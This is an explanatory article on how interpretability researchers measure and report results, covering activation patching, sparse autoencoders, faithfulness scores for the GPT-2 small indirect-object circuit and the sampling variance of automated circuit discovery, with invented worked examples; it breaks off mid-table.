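# Reporting interpretability results: spread across prompts, single-input claims and the limits of visualisations

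## From a measurement inside a network to a published claim

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to recover it by measurement. In mechanistic interpretability, they look for the internal components that carry out a behaviour. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), researchers using earlier methods tried to explain why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic researchers study how the model solves a general class of problems. They can still only measure the network on particular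 inputs, and they make a series of choices when they generalise from those inputs to the whole class.

### How a transformer scores the next word

Most of this research now concerns transformer language models. A transformer takes a text, called the prompt, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then refines the vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each bringing information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, and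 its smallest units, neurons, each compute a single number. Each part adds its result to the vector that came in, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that a part produces on a given input.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score per token, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88 and 12 per cent. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows that the logits come from a sum of the outputs of all the parts, because each layer adds its output to the vector. It is therefore natural to ask how much a given head contributed to a given answer.

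### Features and sparse autoencoders

Neurons, attention heads and layers are built into a network by its engineers, but they are awkward units for explaining what it does. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, and whole layers are too coarse. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one concept each. A direction here is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active.

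The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the original vector from the few nonzero ones. Each entry in the list corresponds to one direction. Researchers then look at the texts that make an entry nonzero and name it.

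The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put the output of an autoencoder with 16 million entries back into GPT-4, whose prediction error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The list of entries also depends on the training text. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat-formatted text had one. The training objective doesn't single out one list either, because many different sparse decompositions can score about equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The claim "The model has a feature for refusal" is therefore about the model, the autoencoder and the training text together.

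### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. In ablation, they replace an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods are imprecise. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location, and an ablation may disturb any of these.

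Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces an activation from one prompt with the activation from another prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one part's activation copied over from the clean run. The outcome is often a logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". With invented numbers:

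| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Corrupted, one head restored | 14 | 12 | +2 |

Restoring the head moved the difference from −4 to +2, which is 6 of the 8 points between the corrupted and the clean run, so the normalised score is 6 / 8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values outside this range can occur. For example, a patched difference of +5 would score 1.125.

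A high score can mislead because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, the logit difference also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose the patch had just damaged the computation, leaving the logit for "Paris" at 11 and lowering the one for "Rome" to 11. The difference would be 0 and the score 0.5, although the logit for "Paris" had not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

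The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. If two heads are both needed for "Paris", restoring only one in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other still has its activations from the Colosseum prompt, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back and corrupting one has no effect. Two experimenters who patch in different directions could therefore measure the same head correctly and report "no effect" in one case and "essential" in the other.

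### Summarising many prompts

Papers seldom report results for only one pair of prompts. Suppose the same head, patched on eight pairs of landmarks, restores 10, 20, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 and 120 per cent of the logit difference (invented numbers again). The statistical terms that recur in this literature apply to these numbers as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum divided by the count | 560 / 8 = 70 |
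| Median | The middle value in order of size | 80 |
| Interquartile range | The span that holds the middle half of the values | 45 to 90, the medians of the lower and upper four |
| Coefficient of variation | The standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) divided by the mean | 37 / 70 = 0.53 |
| Confidence interval | A range from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 per cent | About 39 to 101 for the mean, by the textbook formula |
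| Bootstrap | Repeating an analysis on datasets redrawn with replacement from the original, to see how much the result moves | A redraw with 10 twice and only one 90 has a mean of 60 |
| Jaccard index | The items two sets share divided by the items in either | Heads {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}: 2 / 5 = 0.4 |

Readers can easily confuse the confidence interval with the interquartile range. With 800 prompts spread in the same way, the confidence interval for the mean would shrink to about 68 to 72, while the interquartile range would stay at 45 to 90. The researcher would know the mean precisely, but the head would still restore 20 per cent or less on a quarter of the prompts.

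### Four steps, and what each can add

To report a finding, researchers choose the inputs, run a method, display the result and then word the claim. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that choices about measurement are part of the evidence for an interpretation.

The prompts used in a patching experiment determine which parts of the network it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them picks out parts that respond to the change of person. A part that registers "this is about a political leader", or "the answer is a country", does the same thing on both prompts, so the experiment misses it. If the paper then claims to have found the circuit (the set of parts and connections) for naming a leader's country, it implies that it found those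 parts too. The result also depends on whether the average includes prompts the model gets wrong. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL was right 49 per cent of the time. Averaging over all such prompts mixes recall with failed recall, while averaging over only the successes describes a narrower population. Either can be defended if the paper states which one it used. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists hand-picked examples among the field's common pitfalls and recommends random or complete slices of data, with the negative cases reported.

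Readers may mistake the effects of a method's settings for properties of the network. Earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's tokens, and found that factual recall concentrates in the early-middle feed-forward layers. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another landmark or name instead, the clear peak around layer 16 was no longer salient. Across their settings, the noise method gave peaks two to five times as high. They do not call the noise result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper result. Still, the height of the peak depends partly on how the prompt is corrupted. Ablation can also distort results, because other parts of the network can compensate for the one removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other parts made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a head contributing one logit would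 appear to contribute 0.3.

A plot can make a gradual change look abrupt. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted a single patching experiment on GPT-2 medium in several units. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, while the rank of the right answer jumps earlier, around layer 15, and barely moves elsewhere. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Someone who saw only the probability curve would conclude that layer 17 was decisive. Heat maps, with one coloured cell per head, can make small effects look large. The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this work, plots values on a red-to-blue scale centred on zero. Unless the researcher also fixes the ends of the scale, the strongest effect gets the deepest colour, however small it is. And if each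 cell holds a mean, a head that restores 70 per cent on every prompt looks the same as the head in the table above.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by a three-rung ladder from the statistics of causation: association (the activation goes along with the behaviour), intervention (changing the activation changes the behaviour) and counterfactual (on this very input, a different activation would have led to a different output). Patching supports the claim that intervening on a head changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the claim that the head is the mechanism, since other routes through the network may produce the same behaviour. Hu and colleagues separate three claims that writers often conflate: that a part represents some information, that the network uses that information, and that the part plays a particular role in the computation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible,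 Yet Not Transferable* (2026) goes further and assigns a part a semantic role only if matched interventions support that role, even when the part matters to behaviour, carries readable information and recovers when an ablation is reversed.

Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of the method with the rung of the language in 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 they could score, 53.5 per cent could be read as claiming more than the method supports, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63, from a bootstrap that resampled whole papers. The figure is less certain than the interval suggests, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the labels under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the labelling their rates ran from 34 to 66 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how single verbs are classified. The study's codebook treats "encodes" as a claim on the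 top rung, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of mere association. Joshi and colleagues say that the count does not show whether the findings are right. It does show that readers cannot rely on the verb to work out what was done.

### Four levels of claim

A claim has a scope as well as a strength. A single-input claim is about what the model did on one prompt, while a population claim is about what it does across a stated set of prompts, which can be narrow or very wide. The example below words one finding about head 3 in layer 14 at four levels. Both the finding and the head are invented.

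1. One prompt: "On 'The Eiffel Tower is in', patched against 'The Colosseum is in', head 14.3 restored 75 per cent of the logit difference."
2. One sentence template: "Across 200 landmarks placed in 'The [landmark] is in', head 14.3 restored a median of 60 per cent, with an interquartile range of 35 to 80."
3. One task: "When the model names the city of a landmark, head 14.3 restores much of the answer, whatever the phrasing."
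4. The whole model: "Head 14.3 is where the model looks up locations."

Each wording needs evidence beyond what supports the one above it. The template claim needs many landmarks. The task claim needs questions, longer passages and sentences that put the landmark last, because a head might respond to the word "in" as much as to the landmark. The claim about the whole model also needs evidence about everything else the head does, including on text that mentions no places. Patching experiments on landmark sentences cannot provide this, since patching results do not show how a model behaves outside the prompts used, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The inference from many inputs to one also fails, because a median of 60 per cent over 200 landmarks does not show what the head did for the Eiffel Tower.

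Even the widest of the four covers only one trained model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asked what carries over to other models. He compared nine training runs, each from a different random start, at each of four model sizes, and tracked heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at about the same stage in every run, near the thousandth training step, but their position in the network varied considerably more. A researcher could reasonably expect to find such a head in a new model of the same family, but would have little reason to look for it at the same position.

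## The indirect-object circuit: one average and the spread behind it

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and reported that the heads achieve 87 per cent of the full model's performance. That figure is a population claim because it compares averages over many generated prompts. When other researchers scored the same circuit on individual prompts, they found large differences, and on a few prompts the circuit scored more than a hundred times as high as the model.

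### How the 26 heads find the name

Mary, who receives the flowers, is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the sentence above has the order BABA, counting the missing last word. "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for" has the order ABBA. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. The wording varies only a little between templates. One template listed in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) begins "Friends John and Mary found a", followed by an object and a place.

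A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads carry out these three steps. At John's second appearance, Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, four S-Inhibition Heads use this signal to shift the attention of three Name Mover Heads away from John. The Name Mover Heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output.

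Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight Backup Name Movers do not normally move the name to the output, but they start doing so if someone ablates the regular Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three regular Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

### The faithfulness formula

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit is enough by ablating the attention heads outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. They left the feed-forward layers intact and replaced the heads' activations with averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These ABC prompts have the same grammar but no repeated name, so the averages keep the information that a name should come next but not which one.

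On a single prompt, faithfulness compares two logit differences (right name minus wrong name):

faithfulness = (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100

A score of 100 per cent means the circuit and the model have the same logit difference. If the model favours the right name, a score above 100 per cent means the circuit favours it more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong name.

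Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all the prompts, for the full model and then for the circuit, rather than comparing the two prompt by prompt. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, a gap of 13 per cent, so the circuit reached 87 per cent. Comparing averages lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the full model had a difference of 3.56 on every prompt, while some circuit had 6.56 on half of them and −0.36 on the other half. That circuit would average 3.10 and also score 87 per cent, but it would choose the wrong name half the time.

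A simpler circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, had a gap of just 0.1, so a good average such as the 87 per cent could not settle which heads belonged. The researchers therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They did when the removed heads were random or formed one functional group, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and model differ by as much as 3.09 logits. These checks can reveal missing heads, but they too compare averages over all the prompts, so they cannot show on which prompts the circuit and the model differ.

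### The same circuit under other tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit as published and varied the test, including what they ablated. A network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges are the connections between them. Ablating a node changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later part receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges, for example from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers, but had tested it by ablating nodes. That lets the 26 heads influence one another through connections that the description doesn't include.

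Miller and colleagues also varied the replacement values, using either averages over ABC prompts (mean ablation) or activations from a single ABC prompt (resample ablation). They varied the prompts and the arithmetic too.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
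| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |
| Average over a larger set of ABC prompts | Steadily higher |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of the logit differences | Substantially higher |

The edge test that respects token positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, and it gave a median score well over 100 per cent. The circuit was meant to reproduce the model, and one that does the task better than the model may be doing it in another way. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines such a case, using prompts that repeat the indirect object's name as well as the subject's. This repetition makes the full model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence like "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small favoured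 the wrong name on 23 per cent of prompts. The circuit outperformed the full model on doubled names, and its advantage seems to have come from the ablation, which had cut the paths from the second "Mary". Restoring ten edges from that position brought the circuit's score down to 0.77 of the full model's, the closest match the paper reports. This shows how a circuit can score highly because ablation has removed information that lowers the full model's score, though it doesn't explain the scores above 100 per cent on ordinary prompts, where only one name repeats.

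Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they do not single out one replacement method as correct. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that work this out. Averages over ABC prompts supply that information, so the circuit only has to pick the name. The score with the whole model ablated can also depend on the method. In a study of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model left it right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduced its accuracy to zero, because the inserted activations came from an athlete in a different sport and encoded a wrong answer.

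The difference between replacement methods also appears in newer work. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the 26 heads at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. Their formula, a common variant, subtracts the score of an empty circuit from both numerator and denominator, so 0 is the fully ablated network and 1 is the full model. A paper could report either number as "the faithfulness of the circuit", and combining all the choices in the table above would produce many more.

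Even when Miller and colleagues held the test fixed, using node-level mean ablation much as Wang and colleagues had, faithfulness scores varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range was as wide as 50 percentage points, and several outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They believe a good circuit's scores should also have low variance, since otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average. They saw similar variability in a circuit for completing Python documentation, where they measured the probability of the right answer.

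### Two ways to average five prompts

The last row of the table, on the order of averaging, is easiest to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 110% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2,000% |
| Mean | 3.22 | 2.72 | 458% |

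Averaging the two sets of logit differences before dividing, the order Wang and colleagues used, gives 2.72 / 3.22, or 84 per cent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 458 per cent. The median of the five percentages is 90, and all three figures are arithmetically correct.

Prompt 5 accounts for most of the 458 per cent mean. The circuit's difference of 2.0 is unremarkable there, but the full model's is only 0.1, so each tenth of a logit in the circuit's output adds 100 percentage points. With a full-model difference of 0.01, the score would be 20,000 per cent, about the size of the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. A change of only 0.2 logits could also reverse the sign. If the full model's difference were −0.1, the score on prompt 5 would be −2,000 per cent and the mean of the percentages would fall from 458 to −342, while the ratio of the means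 would rise from 84 to 86.

Real prompts very probably include such cases. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, and on 0.7 per cent of them, or about 700, it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Its logit differences therefore fall on both sides of zero, and some should be very close to it.

The ratio of means is stable because it is a weighted average of the same percentages, with each prompt's weight proportional to the full model's logit difference. Prompts 1 to 4 each have a weight of 4 / 16.1, or 24.8 per cent, and prompt 5 has 0.6 per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) defend this weighting in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They argue that the evaluation should use sums because the usual discovery methods choose edges by averaging importance scores over prompts, which amounts to explaining the summed behaviour. They also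 argue that, without this weighting, a few near-zero denominators can dominate the average.

Those are good reasons to prefer the ratio of means to the mean of ratios as a single headline number. But its weighting means that a prompt on which the full model barely favours either name hardly counts, and one on which it favours the wrong name has a negative weight. A researcher who wants to know how the model behaves when it is undecided would learn almost nothing from the 84 per cent.

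### What the median leaves out

The median of 90 per cent is not distorted by the outlier, and it describes prompts 1 to 3 fairly well. However, it would still be 90 if prompt 4 scored −500 per cent and prompt 5 a million. On prompt 4 the full model has a clear preference, with a logit difference of 4, and the circuit falls short by 3.6 logits, so the 10 per cent reflects a real failure to reproduce the model. On prompt 5 the percentage is much further from 100, but the gap is only 1.9 logits, and most of the 2,000 per cent comes from dividing by a very small difference. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by giving the gap in logits beside the percentage.

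A median can mislead more seriously when an effect changes sign. Suppose that restoring a head raises the logit difference by 1 on 60 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on the other 40 per cent. The median effect is +1, and the mean is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. One paper could accurately report that the head typically helps, and another that it has no effect on average. A reader of either summary would not learn that restoring the head lowers the logit difference on two prompts in five, or that the effect is never close to zero.

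*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a 2024 forum note, describes how the mean can fail in the same way. When prompts on which an intervention has the expected effect are mixed with prompts on which it does not, the mean over both still appears to confirm the hypothesis as long as the first group dominates. If 20 per cent of the prompts in the example above were harmed instead of 40 per cent, the mean would be +0.5, and a researcher doing a standard analysis would conclude that the head helps with the task.

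The writer had run into this problem twice. In the indirect-object task, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important when tested on all the prompts together, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA ones. The second case involved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. On a set of questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as expected, while a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way. The note is informal and gives no counts, but the first case and the higher BABA scores of Miller and colleagues both suggest that the order of the names marks a real division within the task.

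Such divisions affect the circuit as well as its score, because averaging over prompts can combine two mechanisms in one diagram. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed sums such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, then ran a standard discovery method on the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on the sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on the sums, so the two tasks apparently depend on different mechanisms. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who took the mixture for a single task would have seen good scores and no sign that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

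Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing inside single tasks. They wrote variants of the indirect-object task, for instance with three people instead of two, found a circuit for each, and tested the circuits on one another's prompts. Over three models they compared 21 pairs of variants. In only 3 pairs did both circuits remain faithful on the other variant. In 14, one of the two did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. (Redrawing the discovery prompts within a single variant can also change the circuit.)

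### When one prompt scores badly

Averages can hide a lot, but judging a circuit on individual prompts is also difficult, as Wu and colleagues show. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from its ideal value of 1. They define faithfulness as the change in the circuit's output between a corrupted and a clean prompt, divided by the same change in the full model. One of their examples uses a single prompt from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to choose between singular and plural verbs. A circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on that prompt, so it reproduced either 73 or 127 per cent of the model's change. As they added edges, the unfaithfulness rose sharply to around 80.

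Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the whole network, and a circuit with every edge has zero unfaithfulness. Wu and colleagues suggest that the small circuit matched by coincidence. It may compute a quite different function that happens to cross the model's at this one input, just as a poorly fitted curve can pass through one data point. A larger circuit could be closer to the model over the whole range of inputs but further from it at this input.

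Dividing by a small change in the full model's output then magnifies the gap between the circuit and the model. Suppose that the full model's output changes by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.081 (invented numbers, in units of probability). The unfaithfulness is 80, although the two changes differ by only 8 percentage points. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the prompts with extreme unfaithfulness were usually those on which the full model's change was close to zero, while the gap before division tended to be larger where the model's change was larger. This pattern generally held across three tasks in two small models, though there were exceptions and many correlations were not statistically significant. The scores also varied widely when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation can't come only from an averaged circuit suiting some prompts better than others.

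Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign", where Miller and colleagues had called it concerning. The two papers disagree less than it seems. Small denominators can account for the outliers in the thousands of per cent, but not for a prompt like number 4 in the table, on which the model is confident and the circuit is not. Nor do they by themselves explain why BABA prompts score higher than ABBA prompts. Wu and colleagues also report that when a model's response is weak, the most important edges contribute much less than usual and the minor ones only slightly less, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of what produces the response. A terrible score on one prompt need not mean that the circuit is missing an important part, but it could.

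### The prompts that the model gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested a group of prompts on which parts of the circuit were missing. They checked whether the circuit chooses the same name as the full model, and counted the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

| Replacement values | Normalised faithfulness | Same choice where the model is right | Same choice where the model is wrong |
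|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample ablation | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |

With mean ablation, the circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness but reproduces about one in seven of the model's mistakes. On the rest it gives the correct answer, since only two names are available. The model makes so few errors on this task that a circuit could miss all of them and still agree with the model on about 99 per cent of prompts. Resample ablation lowers the faithfulness and raises the share of errors reproduced, but this is not clearly an improvement, because the circuit then also picks the wrong name on almost 9 per cent of the prompts the model gets right.

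These may again be near-zero prompts, because a model's mistakes tend to have small margins, which a slight disturbance can reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. The difference shrank or disappeared in several settings with multiple-choice science questions, but some of it remained in every indirect-object test. They then searched for heads to add to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. Agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points, and random additions of the same size did worse. At least for this group of prompts, most of the mismatch came from heads that the published circuit leaves out.

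This result complicates the case for the ratio of means. Wu and colleagues want a summary that gives less weight to prompts with a weak response, since percentages for those prompts are unreliable. But weak responses and mistakes often occur together, so such a summary also gives less weight to failures to explain the mistakes. Someone who uses the circuit to find out why GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name would need the error figures, whatever the average is.

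### What to report

A faithfulness score should be reported with the ablation method and the order of averaging, since either can change it by tens of percentage points. The ratio of means is a reasonable headline figure, but readers also need the median and quartiles of the per-prompt scores to see how far typical prompts depart from it. Miller and colleagues also ask for the worst case. The lowest or highest percentage may be extreme only because the full model's logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero, so it helps to report the worst gap in logits and the number of prompts where this happens.

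None of these figures shows which prompts do badly, so the report should also break the scores down by subgroup, preferably chosen in advance. The obvious ways to divide the prompts in this task are by sentence template, by the order of the names, and by whether the model is right. In the discussion under *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, one reply recommends giving the variance beside the mean, but warns that testing one explanation of the variance after another, or trimming the dataset until the variance is small, begins to look like fishing for a result.

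For an invented set of 1,000 prompts, the full statement could still be short: "We ablated all heads outside the circuit with averages over ABC prompts. The ratio of mean logit differences was 84 per cent. Per-prompt scores had a median of 90 per cent and an interquartile range of 65 to 112, and a tenth were below 25. The median was 82 for ABBA prompts and 97 for BABA prompts. The largest gap was 3.9 logits. The full model's logit difference was below 0.2 on 12 prompts. The full model chose the wrong name on 9, and the circuit made the same mistake on 2 of those."

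## Finding the circuit again with different prompts

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand, and later researchers kept those heads fixed while they changed the test. Most circuits are now found by an algorithm that searches the network, and the same algorithm can return a different set of connections when it is run on another sample of prompts from the same task. Some of the lines in a published circuit diagram may therefore reflect the sample more than the network.

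### Scores, averages and a cut

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat automated circuit discovery as a problem of estimating averages. The algorithm works on the network's edges, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491 in their graph. On each prompt, it scores an edge by activation patching, as the change in the output when a corrupted prompt supplies that edge's signal. It then averages each edge's scores over the dataset and keeps the edges with the largest averages. Each average estimates what the score would be over all possible prompts for the task, so it shifts a little when the sample changes. The cut can turn a small shift into a different circuit. In this invented example, the algorithm keeps three edges out of five:

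| Edge | Average size of effect, sample 1 | Average size of effect, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (kept) | 0.88 (kept) |
| B | 0.60 (kept) | 0.61 (kept) |
| C | 0.41 (kept) | 0.39 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.42 (kept) |
| E | 0.10 | 0.11 |

No average moved by more than 0.02, but the Jaccard index of the two circuits is only 2 / 4 = 0.5. Shifts of this size are expected. If an edge's score varies across prompts with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, or about 0.04 for C and D. Edge A is safely in the circuit, but the order of C and D is close to random, and settling it would take thousands of prompts.

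Méloux and colleagues estimate that computing exact scores takes two runs of the network per edge per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts, so researchers usually approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the edge's signal, and multiplies it by the corrupted signal minus the clean one. This assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the signal changes. Suppose the output is the square of the signal, and corruption moves the signal from 3 to 1. The output falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so EAP estimates 6 × (−2) = −12. A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which would bring the estimate close to −8 here.

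### A hundred redrawn datasets

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the scores and circuits vary on three tasks. The model had to complete indirect-object sentences, choose a singular or plural verb, or complete a year so that it was later than the one in the prompt (the Greater-Than task). They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, mostly with EAP-IG.

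They also computed exact scores for GPT-2 small. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation of 0.5. With EAP, the coefficient often exceeded 1. The paper's text gives the 0.5 for the indirect-object task, but the caption of the plot it describes names Greater-Than. An appendix plots the indirect-object scores separately and the limitations section lists both tasks, so the 0.5 probably describes Greater-Than. The coefficient measures the spread of single-prompt scores, and the averages used to choose the circuit vary less. It is also high for any edge whose mean is close to zero, and most of those edges would be left out of the circuit anyway.

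The researchers then reran the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on fresh datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. They compared the resulting circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index and measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The published averages for paraphrases leave out the verb task, which has high errors in both Llama models. The table therefore adds averages calculated from the paper's detailed results for the five model-task combinations that appear in all three conditions.

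| What changed | Jaccard, published | Jaccard, same five | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap redraws | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

On the same five combinations, circuits from fresh datasets have nearly the same error as those from paraphrases, so the published drop from 0.300 to 0.150 comes almost entirely from the missing task. The low overlap under bootstrap remains and is harder to explain. In theory, redrawing a dataset should change an average about as much as collecting a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism withstands a change of prompts better than individual edges withstand sampling noise, but fresh datasets contain sampling noise too. The datasets may have differed in some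 other way, such as size. On indirect-object prompts, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model 66 per cent of the time in the bootstrap runs and 15 per cent in the fresh ones. Redrawing alone is unlikely to produce that difference. The study shows that a circuit can change a lot between samples, but 0.561 is not a reliable estimate of how much a typical circuit will change.

### How two setups came to share three edges

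The lowest overlaps in the study appear when the dataset stays the same and the settings change. On Greater-Than, one setup for the instruction-trained Llama model had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the reference circuit, the one most typical of the seven setups compared. The paper mentions that the setups differed in two settings, and their circuits also differed in size:

| Setup (all EAP-IG) | How it combined scores | What replaced the signal | Edges | Jaccard with reference |
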